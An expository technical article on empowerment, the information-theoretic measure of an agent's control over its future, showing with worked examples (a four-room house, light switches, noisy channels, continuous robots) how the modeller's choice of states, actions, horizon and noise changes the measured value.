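# How the choice of states and actions changes measured empowerment

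## What empowerment measures

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next, expressed in bits. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. A driver on an open road has much more empowerment than a prisoner in a locked cell, regardless of what either of them wants.

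In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a way to score situations without designing a new measure for each task. Their examples were sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a bank account, all of which leave their owner with more options. Researchers have since used empowerment to give simulated agents something to pursue when they have no task. More recently, it has also served as an objective for assistance, as Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. Such an assistant acts to raise a person's empowerment, and can do so without knowing what the person wants. But it will pursue whatever the measure tracks, and the measured value depends partly on the modeller's choices. The same person in the same house can have 2 bits of empowerment or 6.64, depending on how finely the modeller divides the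 floor.

### States, actions and the horizon

The calculation starts from a model of the agent's surroundings that contains no reward or goal. A state is one situation that the model represents as distinct from all others, such as a person standing on a particular square of floor. An action is something the agent can choose to do, such as moving north. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. In a deterministic world, these chances are all 0 or 1. The agent takes one primitive action, the smallest action in the model, at each time step. The horizon is the number of time steps between the choice and the moment the outcome is read.

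### From communication to control

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, published by Shannon in 1948, set out the mathematics behind empowerment. A sender puts a signal into a channel, a receiver gets a possibly garbled signal out, and the theory gives the amount of information that passes between them. Klyubin and his co-authors applied this to behaviour by treating the action as the signal sent, the world as the channel, and the later state as the signal received.

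Two concepts carry the definition. Mutual information is the average amount that one variable reveals about another. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit), and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known, then

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

A panel has one button for a red lamp and one for a green lamp, and someone presses each half the time. If the panel always works, the colour of the lamp reveals which button the person pressed, and the mutual information between button and colour is 1 bit. If the colour is random, the mutual information is 0. If the panel lights the wrong lamp one time in four, the uncertainty about the colour is still 1 bit, but knowing the button only reduces it to 0.81 bits. The mutual information is then 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of what it is when the panel always works. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action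 Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) gives the 0.19-bit figure for the equivalent channel.

Mutual information also depends on the sender's habits. Someone who only ever presses the red button conveys nothing, however good the panel is. Channel capacity removes this dependence: it is the largest mutual information that any distribution of choices could achieve. Empowerment in a state s is the capacity of the channel from action to next state:

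E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

Here A is the action, S′ is the state that follows, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. For a horizon of n steps, a whole sequence of actions takes the place of the single one:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s),

where Sₙ is the state after the last action. This form is open-loop: the agent fixes the sequence in advance and carries it out whatever happens. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out how much this simplifies matters, since each sequence then counts as one action with no inner structure. Closed-loop versions let later actions respond to the states met on the way. In a deterministic world with a known starting point the two give the same value for the final state, because nothing met on the way is news.

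When outcomes are noisy, the maximum usually has no short formula, but a standard procedure that Blahut and Arimoto published in 1972 can find it. The procedure starts by assigning a probability to each action, often the same for all. It then shifts probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most from the average outcome, and repeats this step until the value stops changing.

Empowerment can be zero in a perfectly predictable world or a completely unpredictable one. Capdepuy describes a world in which every action leads to the same sensor reading and another in which the reading is random whatever the agent does. In both, the agent's choice of action makes no difference to the reading.

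### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world the definition reduces to a count, and Salge and colleagues give the derivation. Once the action is known, no uncertainty about the outcome remains, so H(S′|A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S′), the uncertainty about the outcome alone. That uncertainty is greatest when all reachable states are equally likely. With N reachable states it is then log₂ N, and the agent can always bring this about by choosing suitable probabilities for its actions. So

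E(s) = log₂ (number of distinct states reachable from s).

Redundant actions don't increase empowerment, because it is maximised over how often the agent picks each action. Suppose an agent in the corner of a grid can stand still or try to step in any of four directions, two of which are blocked by walls. Its five actions lead to only three squares, because walking into a wall has the same result as standing still. If it picks all five actions equally often, it stays put three times in five, and its choice of action conveys 1.37 bits about where it ends up. The maximum, log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, is reached when it stays put a third of the time and makes each of the two possible moves a third of the time.

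Redundancy grows fast with the horizon. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, works out the case of an infinite open grid with the same five actions. After n steps the agent can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for one step and log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits for two. At five steps there are 3,125 action sequences but only 61 cells to end in, so empowerment is 5.93 bits.

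*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) describes empowerment as reflecting how many behaviours with reliably distinguishable outcomes an agent can carry out from a state. Empowerment is a logarithm, so each extra bit doubles this number. With noise, the number may not be whole. For example, the faulty lamp panel, at 0.19 bits, offers the equivalent of about 1.14 alternatives.

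### A house of four rooms

A person is in a house with four rooms, each five floor squares by five, for 100 squares in all. She can step in four directions or stand still, and her steps never fail. The horizon is long enough for her to reach any square. Ninety-nine steps are enough wherever the doors are, because a shortest path never crosses the same square twice and she can stand still once she arrives.

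Suppose a person can reach any square in a house with four rooms of 25 squares each. Her empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits if each square is a state, but log₂ 4 = 2 bits if each room is a state. The difference of 4.64 bits is log₂ 25, the choice of a square within a room. The person and the house are the same in both calculations, but the second merges the 25 squares in each room into one state. Merging outcomes in this way can never raise empowerment.

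The effect of this choice depends on the horizon. With a horizon of one step, someone in the middle of a room can reach five squares but only one room, so their empowerment is 2.32 bits if the modeller counts squares and 0 bits if the modeller counts rooms. From a square in front of a doorway halfway along a wall, they can still reach five squares, but they can also reach two rooms, so counting rooms gives 1 bit. The two positions therefore differ in empowerment only when the modeller counts rooms.

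A very long horizon has the opposite drawback, because it can give every cell the same empowerment. Klyubin and his co-authors also computed empowerment in a maze of 100 cells. With ten steps, the values ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, which distinguished central cells from dead ends. Salge and colleagues observe that with 100 steps the agent could reach every cell from every other, so the value would be log₂ 100 everywhere. The four-room house is designed this way to keep the arithmetic simple, so its value of 6.64 bits doesn't distinguish good positions from bad ones. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings too powerful for any situation to matter to them, and they leave the right level of resolution as an open research question.

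### Which outcomes count as different

The 2005 paper raises the issue behind the choice between squares and rooms before giving any formula. Its example is whether turning a page with the left hand is a different action from turning it with the right. The two have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling of the moving hand counts as well.

Klyubin and colleagues treat what an agent does as what it can perceive itself doing. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any effect of this, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. In their original formula, the output of the channel is therefore the agent's sensor reading rather than the full state of the world. Actions that have the same effect on the sensor form a single "logical action".

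Their experiments show that measured empowerment depends heavily on what the agent can sense. They placed a box that the agent could push on the open grid and set the horizon at five steps. When the agent perceived only its own position, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box. When it also perceived the box's position, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, equivalent to about 221 combinations of agent and box positions instead of 61 cells. The agent's actions had the same effects on the world in both cases. In another experiment, the sensor gave only a rough bearing to a signal source, with 16 possible readings, so empowerment could not exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Near the source, four different moves were enough to reach that maximum in four steps.

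Under the 2005 definition, the modeller can also treat the whole series of readings as the outcome, instead of only the final one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version of this. The choice can have a large effect on measured empowerment. On the open grid, all five actions lead to different cells, so each of the 3,125 five-step sequences traces a different path. Counting paths gives 11.61 bits, compared with 5.93 bits for counting end points.

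Klyubin's rule works well for a simulated agent, whose sensor is part of the specification. It is much less helpful for a person, who can perceive differences far smaller than a floor square. Applied literally, the rule would divide states as finely as eyes and skin can resolve, and most of those differences do not matter to anyone. In practice, modellers choose which differences to count. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained an agent in a survival game whose observations consist of 1,345 numbers, but defined its empowerment over the contents of its inventory alone. They did not want it to seek fine control over its own health, hunger and thirst, because that could include learning to make itself less healthy. That decision is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about what is worth controlling, which the formula does not provide.

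### Potential and effective empowerment

Empowerment is a maximum, so it describes what an agent could do, not what it does. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left. Capdepuy separated this potential flow of information from the actual flow, which is the amount that the agent's real behaviour sends. These are now called potential and effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the maximum over all ways of behaving. Effective empowerment is the mutual information for one given set of behaviours, with no maximisation, so it can equal potential empowerment but never exceed it.

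If each room of the house counts as one state, the person's potential empowerment is 2 bits. If she always ends up in the kitchen, her effective empowerment is 0. If she ends up there half the time, in the bedroom a quarter of the time and in each of the other two rooms an eighth of the time, her effective empowerment is 1.75 bits. It reaches 2 bits only if she ends up in each room equally often.

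Ji and colleagues warn that the literature sometimes conflates potential and effective empowerment. They illustrate the two with a hiker, who raises her potential empowerment by climbing to a peak from which many trails lead down, and exercises effective empowerment by setting off down one of them. The difference matters for an assistant. One that raises a person's potential empowerment opens doors in her house but leaves her free to stay in the kitchen. One that raises her effective empowerment scores higher when she wanders evenly through the house, even if she would rather stay in the kitchen. "Empowerment" on its own normally means the potential kind. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that the behaviour that achieves the maximum is used to score the state, not to predict what the human will do.

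### What the modeller can vary

A figure such as 6.64 bits depends on how the modeller divides outcomes, whether they merge starting states, and which actions they list. They may compute a separate value for each square on which the person might begin, or a single value for someone whose position is unknown. The 2008 paper notes that the separate values are on average at least as high as the single one. The list of actions may contain only single steps, or also options such as "go to the kitchen", which take several steps but count as one choice. Ji and colleagues note that earlier authors differ in what they take as the input to the channel. Some use the next action, some a fixed sequence of actions, and others a whole rule for responding to events.

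Duration can be a fixed number of steps or a random stopping time that gives earlier outcomes more weight than later ones. Both 2026 papers by Ji and co-authors use a random stopping time. The estimation method matters when the world is too large for exact calculation. For instance, the skill-learning method in *Scaling Empowered Agents* targets a lower bound on empowerment, so a low figure may reflect poor learning rather than a lack of control.

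Finally, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe goals as completely absent from empowerment. They compare it with a measure of power that uses a goal family, the set of goals a person might have, and the probability that she would attain each one if she pursued it. Suppose the kitchen door jams and a new door opens onto a storeroom of 25 squares. The person can still reach 100 squares and four rooms, so her empowerment is still 6.64 bits by square and 2 bits by room, even though she can no longer get to her food.

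## How merging or splitting states changes the value

Merging the squares into rooms lowered the empowerment of the person in the house by 4.64 bits. A modeller can calculate in advance the most that such a merger could lower empowerment, and some mergers don't lower it at all.

Some recent papers explicitly include how states are merged in the definition of empowerment. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines empowerment for a fixed starting state, a fixed horizon and a fixed function that maps the final state to the outcome that counts. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a matrix called a sensor, which selects the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control. Selecting every component gives the ordinary empowerment value for the full state.

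*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) calls one grouping of states finer than another if any two states grouped together in the first are also grouped together in the second. Squares, for example, are finer than rooms. Some groupings can't be compared this way. If every room has tiles of the same four colours, grouping the squares by colour is neither finer nor coarser than grouping them by room.

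### The most that merging outcomes can cost

Let S′ be the outcome in fine states, such as squares, and G the outcome in merged states, such as rooms. The square determines the room, so G is a function of S′. The bounds then follow in three steps.

The chain rule for mutual information splits what the action reveals about the square into two parts. One part is what it reveals about the room, and the other is what it reveals about the square once the room is known:

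I(A; S′) = I(A; G) + I(A; S′ | G).

The last term cannot be negative, so I(A; G) ≤ I(A; S′) for every way of choosing actions. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Because the bound holds for every way of choosing actions, it also holds for the maximum, so E_merged ≤ E.

The last term also cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains about the square once the room is known. If m is the largest number of reachable fine states in any one merged state, that uncertainty is at most log₂ m. Applying this to the action probabilities that maximise I(A; S′) gives the upper bound. Together,

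E_merged ≤ E ≤ E_merged + log₂ m.

With a long horizon, the house reaches the upper bound exactly: 2 + log₂ 25 = 6.64 bits. With a horizon of one step, the empowerment of someone on the square in front of a doorway falls between the bounds. She can reach five squares, four of them in her own room, so m is 4. Her empowerment is 1 bit when measured by room, so it can be at most 1 + log₂ 4 = 3 bits when measured by square. The actual value is 2.32 bits. Squares she cannot reach within the horizon don't count towards m.

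The bounds depend on how many states the modeller merges, but the choice of which states to merge affects comparisons. Grouping by tile colour or by room gives the person four outcomes and a value of 2 bits. If someone locks the kitchen while she is outside it, her value by room falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Her value by colour stays at 2 bits, because she can still find every colour in the other rooms.

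When outcomes are noisy, the size of the loss also depends on which ones are merged. *Greedy-Merge Degrading has Optimal Power-Law* (2017), a paper on communication channels, gives an example with two inputs and four outputs, where the outputs are to be reduced to two. Repeatedly merging the pair of outputs with the smallest immediate loss removes 0.16 of the mutual information in total, while the best grouping removes only 0.13. A modeller who merges states this way can therefore miss the best grouping.

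The effect can be large on a real machine. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues laid a Sony AIBO robot dog on a desk and had it tilt its head to a random angle every two seconds, 1,000 times. An infrared sensor in the head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. Angles and distances both vary continuously, so the researchers divided each into bins of equal size and tried different numbers of bins. From the same recording, they obtained empowerment values between 0.52 and 2.03 bits. Part of that spread comes from changing the number of bins for the robot's actions rather than for its sensor.

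### When merging outcomes costs nothing

Merging is free when the term I(A; S′ | G) is zero, so that the exact fine state gives no further clue to the action once the merged state is known. This happens when the fine states within each merged state keep the same proportions whatever the agent does. For two states s₁ and s₂ that the modeller merges, the condition is

p(s₁ | a) = α · p(s₂ | a) for every action a,

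with the same constant α for all actions. Suppose the modeller cuts each square of the house into 100 parts, but the person's foot lands on a random part of the square whatever she does. There are now 10,000 outcomes, and the upper bound would allow 13.29 bits. Her empowerment is still 6.64 bits, because the exact part of the square depends on chance alone. The proportions need to hold only for the actions that the maximum actually uses. An action that the best mix never includes can break them without changing the value.

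*Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier version of this condition to help agents explore. It treats two observations as equivalent if both give the same evidence about the previous observation and action. If one way of behaving makes the first observation three times as likely as another way does, it must also make the second three times as likely. The paper's example is a state that produces one set of observations 80% of the time and another set 20% of the time. A modeller could split it into two states, but no experiment could distinguish that model from the original, and the split would add nothing to empowerment.

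Bastankhah and colleagues prove a result of this kind, which they call backward aliasing, for empowerment itself. Their agent learns a set of behaviours and a model that predicts from the outcome which behaviour the agent used. They show that this model will treat two outcomes as the same if, from every starting state, either both are out of reach or the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every behaviour. This ratio may differ from one starting state to another. The proof uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The ratio appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so each behaviour has the same probability given either outcome.

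They also tested what happens when a model merges outcomes that fail the condition. In a small world that they could solve exactly, they forced the model to treat two outcomes as the same, even though different behaviours led to them. Empowerment fell from 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, or one bit) to 0.

### Features outside a person's control, and trivial ones within it

A detailed model of a house includes many things that the person in it cannot affect. Bastankhah and colleagues distinguish features that the agent can control, such as its position, from two kinds that it cannot. One kind still affects what the agent's actions do, as a lock on a timer would, while the other does not, like the weather for someone who stays indoors.

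They prove that features like the weather add nothing to empowerment. If the model records ten kinds of weather along with the person's square, the number of states rises from 100 to 1,000, but her empowerment stays at 6.64 bits. This isn't obvious, because her behaviour can depend on the weather. "Go to the kitchen if it rains and to the bedroom if it doesn't" is a different behaviour from always going to either room, and we can tell them apart only if the model records the weather. In the house, though, she still has only 100 squares to end on whatever the weather, so her choice can carry no more than log₂ 100 bits.

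The general proof also covers noisy worlds. It starts with any set of behaviours that react to the weather, and finds the final weather for which the person's position reveals most about her behaviour. It then replaces each behaviour with one that ignores the weather and acts as the original would have acted, on average, before that final weather. The replacements lead to the same positions as the originals did under that final weather, so they carry at least as much information as the originals did on average over all weathers.

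The experiments tested whether learned models ignore such features in practice. The researchers added random, uncontrollable numbers to the observations of agents in three simulated environments: a maze, a four-legged robot and a kitchen that the agent sees as an image. After training, the learned description of the state was about 1,000 times more sensitive to the real features than to the added noise. This held even when the researchers made the networks much larger, with ample capacity to memorise the noise. The experiments measured the networks' sensitivity to these features rather than the value of empowerment, so the claim about the value rests on the proof.

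Bastankhah and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the learned description separates any two states that differ in a feature the agent can control. The relevant part of the world must be deterministic, and for any two of its states there must be a starting point from which the agent can reach both in the given number of steps. They checked this in 50 random worlds of five states each, and no two states in the same world received the same description.

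They present this as an advantage, and it is one for an agent that doesn't yet know its task. They compare it with bisimulation, a method that merges states when they lead to the same rewards and the same future. In a maze where the reward depended only on the agent's east–west position, bisimulation became much less sensitive to the agent's north–south position, which the agent might need for its next task. But a description that keeps every controllable feature also keeps the trivial ones. It includes the angle of a picture on the wall just as it includes the state of the front door, because the person can change both. Removing the picture's angle requires judging which details any goal depends on.

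The guarantee doesn't extend to all noisy worlds, and Bastankhah and colleagues give a counterexample. From each of two states, one action always leads to outcome J and another always leads to outcome L. A third action leads to J with probability 0.2 from one state and 0.5 from the other, and otherwise to L. The action distribution that achieves the maximum never includes the third action, because that action only mixes the outcomes of the other two. Empowerment is therefore 1 bit from both states, and the difference between them doesn't appear in the learned description.

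### A door and a dial

Splitting states matters most when a modeller compares two situations, because it can change which one scores higher. In a deterministic world, the value is the logarithm of a sum:

E = log₂ (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_k),

where k is the number of merged states within reach and each n is the number of reachable fine states in one of them. If every n is the same, splitting adds the same amount to every situation and all differences survive. If the numbers differ, the most finely divided parts of the world dominate the total.

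Suppose the person is locked in one room of the house, and unlocking the door would give her access to the other three. If each square counts as one outcome, unlocking the door takes her from 25 outcomes to 100, a gain of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the modeller divides every square into 100 parts and she can choose which part to stand on, she goes from 2,500 outcomes to 10,000, which is still a gain of 2 bits. However, the finer division raises her total with the door open from 6.64 to 13.29 bits. Even finer divisions would raise the total without limit, which becomes an acute problem when position is continuous.

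Now suppose the modeller divides only one room into 2,500 small squares, while the other three rooms keep 25 each. If the person is locked in the finely divided room, unlocking the door raises the number of outcomes she can reach from 2,500 to 2,575, a gain of 0.04 bits. If she is locked in one of the other rooms, unlocking the door raises it from 25 to 2,575, a gain of 6.69 bits.

| How the modeller divides the floor | Locked in (bits) | Door open (bits) | Gain (bits) |
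|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 squares | 4.64 | 6.64 | 2 |
| Every square cut into 100 | 11.29 | 13.29 | 2 |
| One room cut finely, person inside it | 11.29 | 11.33 | 0.04 |
| One room cut finely, person in another room | 4.64 | 11.33 | 6.69 |

A modeller can easily divide states unevenly like this by accident. For example, this would happen if the modeller used sensor readings as states in a home with a precise motion sensor in the living room and a simple door contact sensor in the bedroom.

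Objects have the same effect as floors. Suppose the person carries a dial that she can set to any of 1,000 positions, and the model records its setting. Each square then corresponds to 1,000 states, so the dial adds log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits wherever she is. Unlocking the door still adds 2 bits. If an assistant could either unlock the door or give her the dial, and chose the larger gain in empowerment, it would give her the dial and leave her locked in whenever the dial had more than four recorded positions.

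A dial fixed to the kitchen wall also distorts the value of unlocking the door. While the person is locked in the bedroom, she cannot turn the dial and has 25 possible outcomes. Once the door is open, she can set the dial and then walk to any square, which gives her 100,000 possible outcomes. Unlocking the door is therefore worth 11.97 bits, of which 9.97 come from the dial.

Splitting states can also erase differences in empowerment between situations. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses its position and every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then leaves a different record, even if the agent spent the whole time walking into a wall. For five steps, the value is 11.61 bits everywhere, whether the agent is walled in on a single square or standing in an open field. Counting paths on the open grid gives the same value.

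### Merging starting states

A modeller may also merge the person's starting states, for example by computing one value for "somewhere in the bedroom". *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* calls the value "context-free" when it ignores the state of the environment altogether. An agent that uses empowerment to choose where to go needs separate values for different places, since a single value gives it nothing to compare.

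The merged value can never exceed the average of the separate ones. Let R be the starting state, with probability w(r) for each possible state r, and suppose the person chooses her action without knowing R. The effect of each action in the merged model is then the average of its effects from the separate states. Mutual information is convex in these effects, which means that an average channel carries no more information than the separate channels carry on average. The chain rule shows why:

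I(A; S′) ≤ I(A; S′, R) = I(A; S′ | R) ≤ Σ w(r) E(r).

The first inequality holds because adding the starting state to the outcome cannot reduce the information. The equality holds because the person's choice is independent of R, so R alone gives no information about the action. The last step holds because the information sent from each starting state is at most the empowerment there. The chain holds for every way of choosing actions, so it also holds for the best one.

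Merging two states can reduce measured empowerment to zero. For example, one light switch might turn a lamp on when it is up, while another turns an identical lamp on when it is down. A person at either switch controls whether the lamp is on, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. If the two starting states are merged with equal weight, putting the switch up turns the lamp on half the time, and so does putting it down. Her choice then has no effect on the probability that the lamp is on, so the merged value is 0.

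The missing bit returns if the outcome also records which switch it was. She still doesn't know the wiring when she acts, but anyone who later sees both the wiring and the lamp can work out what she did. She cannot control the wiring, but it affects what her actions do, so it is not safe to drop as the weather is. In Klyubin and colleagues' definition for separate starting states, both the sender and the receiver know the state, but for the switches only the receiver needs to know it.

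The loss can also occur when the squares in a room offer different choices. For example, a bedroom might have 25 squares and one doorway, with a horizon of one step and rooms as outcomes. The person has 1 bit on the square in front of the doorway and 0 bits on the other 24, so the average is 0.04 bits. If the modeller merges all 25 starting squares with equal weight, stepping towards the doorway's wall takes her into the next room only one time in 25, and the capacity of the channel from her action to the resulting room is 0.02 bits. Neither figure shows that she can choose between rooms from only one square.

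Merging only some of the starting states gives a value in between. Salge and colleagues write the relation as

E_free ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R),

where E_free makes no distinction between starting states, E(K) averages over groups of them and E(R) averages over the individual states. They look for the simplest grouping K that loses nothing, so that E(K) = E(R). Such a grouping keeps apart only those states whose difference matters to what the agent can do.

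Klyubin and colleagues searched for a grouping of this kind with the robot dog. During the recording, they had repeatedly placed a book in front of the robot and removed it, which changed how tilting the head affected the distance reading. Treating "book" and "no book" as separate starting states raised empowerment from 0.52–2.03 bits to 0.61–2.15 bits, depending on the bins. They then used an evolutionary search to build a simple two-state memory that received only the robot's own actions and readings, selecting the versions that raised empowerment most. Where the book made a real difference, empowerment with these versions usually came close to its value with full knowledge of the book, so the search had in effect found a way to detect it.

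Merging two starting states can remove a person's control even when both states offer the same amount of it. Bastankhah and colleagues consider two versions of a game in which one button makes a character jump and another makes it crouch, with the buttons swapped between versions. They prove that an agent trained to maximise empowerment will describe the two versions identically, because they offer the same choice of results. The two light switches also offered the same choice of results, yet merging them destroyed all the person's control. These findings are consistent because the trained agent still sees which version it is playing and presses the right button for it, whereas someone who has to pick a button without knowing the version has no control over the result.

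### Models built from merged states

Over several steps, each merged state is both the outcome of one step and the start of the next, and a grouping that suits one role may not suit the other. Bastankhah and colleagues illustrate this with a door that is open half the time, whatever the agent does. "At the locked door" and "at the open door" are equally likely results of walking there, so they can be merged as outcomes without changing the measured value. They differ as starting states, though, because the agent can go through only the open door.

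A model that merges states may lose the Markov property, which holds when the next state depends only on the current state and action. Vereecken and colleagues give a small example. From a starting state, action a leads to one middle state and action b to another, and the modeller merges the two middle states. Taking action a next leads to one final state if the previous action was a and to a different one if it was b. The merged state does not record the previous action, so the merged state and the next action are not enough to determine the final state.

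The usual remedy is to give each fine state a fixed weight within its merged state and average the transition probabilities. Vereecken and colleagues point out that many weightings are possible, so one grouping can produce many merged models. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that there may be no correct fixed weights. In their example, with four states and two actions, an averaged model gives one transition a probability of 0.5, but an observer who knew the previous state and action would give it a probability of 1. Keeping the weights accurate can require remembering an unlimited number of past steps, because the agent may repeat an uninformative action any number of times before the difference matters.

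These errors can raise measured empowerment as well as lower it. Suppose a person is in one of two unconnected chambers, x or y. The only exit from x is on the left, and the only exit from y is on the right. At each step she can push left, push right or wait. Pushing on the wrong side does nothing, and once outside she stays outside. From x she can end up either still inside or outside on the left, and from y either still inside or outside on the right. Her true empowerment is therefore log₂ 2 = 1 bit in either chamber, however many steps she has.

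The modeller now merges x and y into one state, "inside", with equal weights. In the merged model, a push in either direction succeeds with probability 1/2. Three steps give the value for n attempts.

If she pushes left every time, the model predicts that she will still be inside with probability e = 2⁻ⁿ, and outside on the left otherwise. Pushing right every time gives the same probabilities, with outside on the right instead of the left. If she waits every time, she stays inside for certain. Mixed sequences don't increase empowerment, because their outcome probabilities are weighted averages of these three cases.

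Let t be the total probability that she ends up outside, divided equally between left and right. The uncertainty about the outcome is then h(t) + t, where h(t) = −t log₂ t − (1 − t) log₂ (1 − t) is the uncertainty about whether she is outside, and the extra t is one bit for the side whenever she is. To be outside with probability t she must push with probability t/(1 − e), and each time she does, h(e) bits of uncertainty remain about the result. The mutual information is therefore

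h(t) + t − t · h(e)/(1 − e).

An expression of the form h(t) + ct has a maximum of log₂ (1 + 2ᶜ). Here c is 1 − h(e)/(1 − e), so the merged model gives

E = log₂ (1 + 2^(1 − h(e)/(1 − e))).

For comparison, the table includes the value for someone who really is in x or y with equal probability but doesn't know which.

| Attempts | True value in x or y | Chamber unknown | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
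| 1 | 1 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 1.585 |

The merged model's value is too low for one or two attempts and too high for three or more. In the model, each push is an independent coin toss, so someone who keeps pushing left will almost certainly get out on the left. In reality, a person in y can push left forever without success. With enough attempts, she can reliably choose among three outcomes in the model, so its value approaches log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The limit is the same for unequal weights, as long as neither is zero.

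Not knowing the starting chamber doesn't explain the excess. With two attempts, someone who doesn't know which chamber she is in can still guarantee that she gets out, by trying both sides, or stays in, by waiting, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. The bound on merged starting states rules out a higher value, since both chambers have a value of 1. That bound doesn't apply to the merged model, because it covers averaging only once, at the start, and the merged model averages again at every step.

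Collecting more data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) examines agents that learn a model from merged states as they act. Most existing guarantees for such learning assume independent samples, but merging states can make the samples depend on one another. The paper restores the guarantees when the states merged into a group have similar rewards and similar chances of leading to any given group.

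If those chances are equal for every action, the weights no longer matter, because any weighted average of equal numbers is that same number. The merged model then gives the correct probabilities at every step. The chambers do not meet this condition, since pushing left opens an exit from x but not from y. The rooms of the house do not meet it either, because a step north leads into the next room from one square but not from the others. The value of 2 bits for the house is still correct, because that calculation tracks the person from square to square and merges the squares into rooms only for the final outcome.

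## Continuous states and the smallest difference that counts

Position, speed and temperature are continuous, so a modeller can always choose a finer grid. If a person can reach any point in a range of length R and the grid spacing is d, she has about R/d possible outcomes and about log₂(R/d) bits of empowerment. In a 10-metre corridor, that gives 3.32 bits with a spacing of one metre, 9.97 bits with one centimetre and 13.29 bits with one millimetre. Halving d adds one bit for each dimension she controls, so it adds two bits on an open floor.

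Without noise, this growth has no limit, and the value stops being useful. If the agent has a fixed list of action sequences, nearly every sequence ends in a slightly different place, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sequences in almost every state (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012, *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*). With 125 sequences, the value would be 6.97 bits in all of those states, good or bad. If the actions are continuous too, the number of distinguishable outcomes is infinite and so is empowerment (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2012, *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*).

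### Noise as a resolution

Noise makes the value finite because it makes neighbouring outcomes overlap. In the simplest model, the Gaussian channel, the outcome is the person's aim plus an error drawn from a bell curve. Let P be the largest variance her aims may have and N the variance of the error. A bell curve with variance v has uncertainty ½ log₂(2πe·v), which is the most that any distribution with that variance can have. The outcome has variance P + N at most, and once the aim is known only the error's variance N remains. Subtracting the two uncertainties gives the capacity:

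C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

For example, a person walks to a chosen point in a long corridor. The points she aims for have a standard deviation of 3 metres, so P is 9, and her stopping error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, so N is 0.01. Her empowerment is ½ log₂ 901 = 4.91 bits, or about 30 distinguishable positions. If that error falls to 5 centimetres, her empowerment rises to 5.91 bits. Halving the noise adds about one bit, as halving the grid spacing did, but refining the grid far below the noise adds almost nothing.

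### Two methods and the noise they assume

Jung and his co-authors tested empowerment on three simulated machines: a pendulum with a weak motor, a bicycle, and an acrobot, a two-link robot that hangs from a bar. They kept the states continuous but gave each machine a short list of actions. For every action sequence, their method predicts an end state and places a bell curve around it. It draws 200 random points from each curve to estimate how much the curves overlap, and uses the Blahut–Arimoto procedure to find the best mix of sequences.

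The simulations were deterministic, so Jung and colleagues added noise, with a variance of 0.01 for the pendulum and the acrobot and 0.001 for the bicycle. They suggest interpreting it as limited precision in the agent's actions or sensors. The noise level greatly affects the result. If two actions lead to points 0.2 apart, the choice between them carries 0.91 bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.49 bits at 0.1 and 0.04 bits at 0.4. Jung and colleagues warn that too little noise makes every outcome count as distinct, while too much makes all outcomes indistinguishable. They had no better way to set the level than trial and error, separately for each machine.

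With these settings, an agent that always moved towards the next state with the highest empowerment swung the pendulum up and balanced it, almost as directly as a controller designed for that goal. Using the same rule, the agent also kept the bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions and brought the acrobot into a handstand. So empowerment can pick out useful states in a continuous world, at least when someone has tuned the noise and the horizon to the machine.

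The effect of the noise level also depends on the units of each state variable. In the bicycle model, the roll angle, in radians, and the roll rate, in radians per second, have the same noise variance. The permitted range of angles is about 13 standard deviations wide, while the range of roll rates is about 400. Relative to these ranges, the model therefore distinguishes rates about 30 times more finely than angles, although nothing about bicycles requires this difference.

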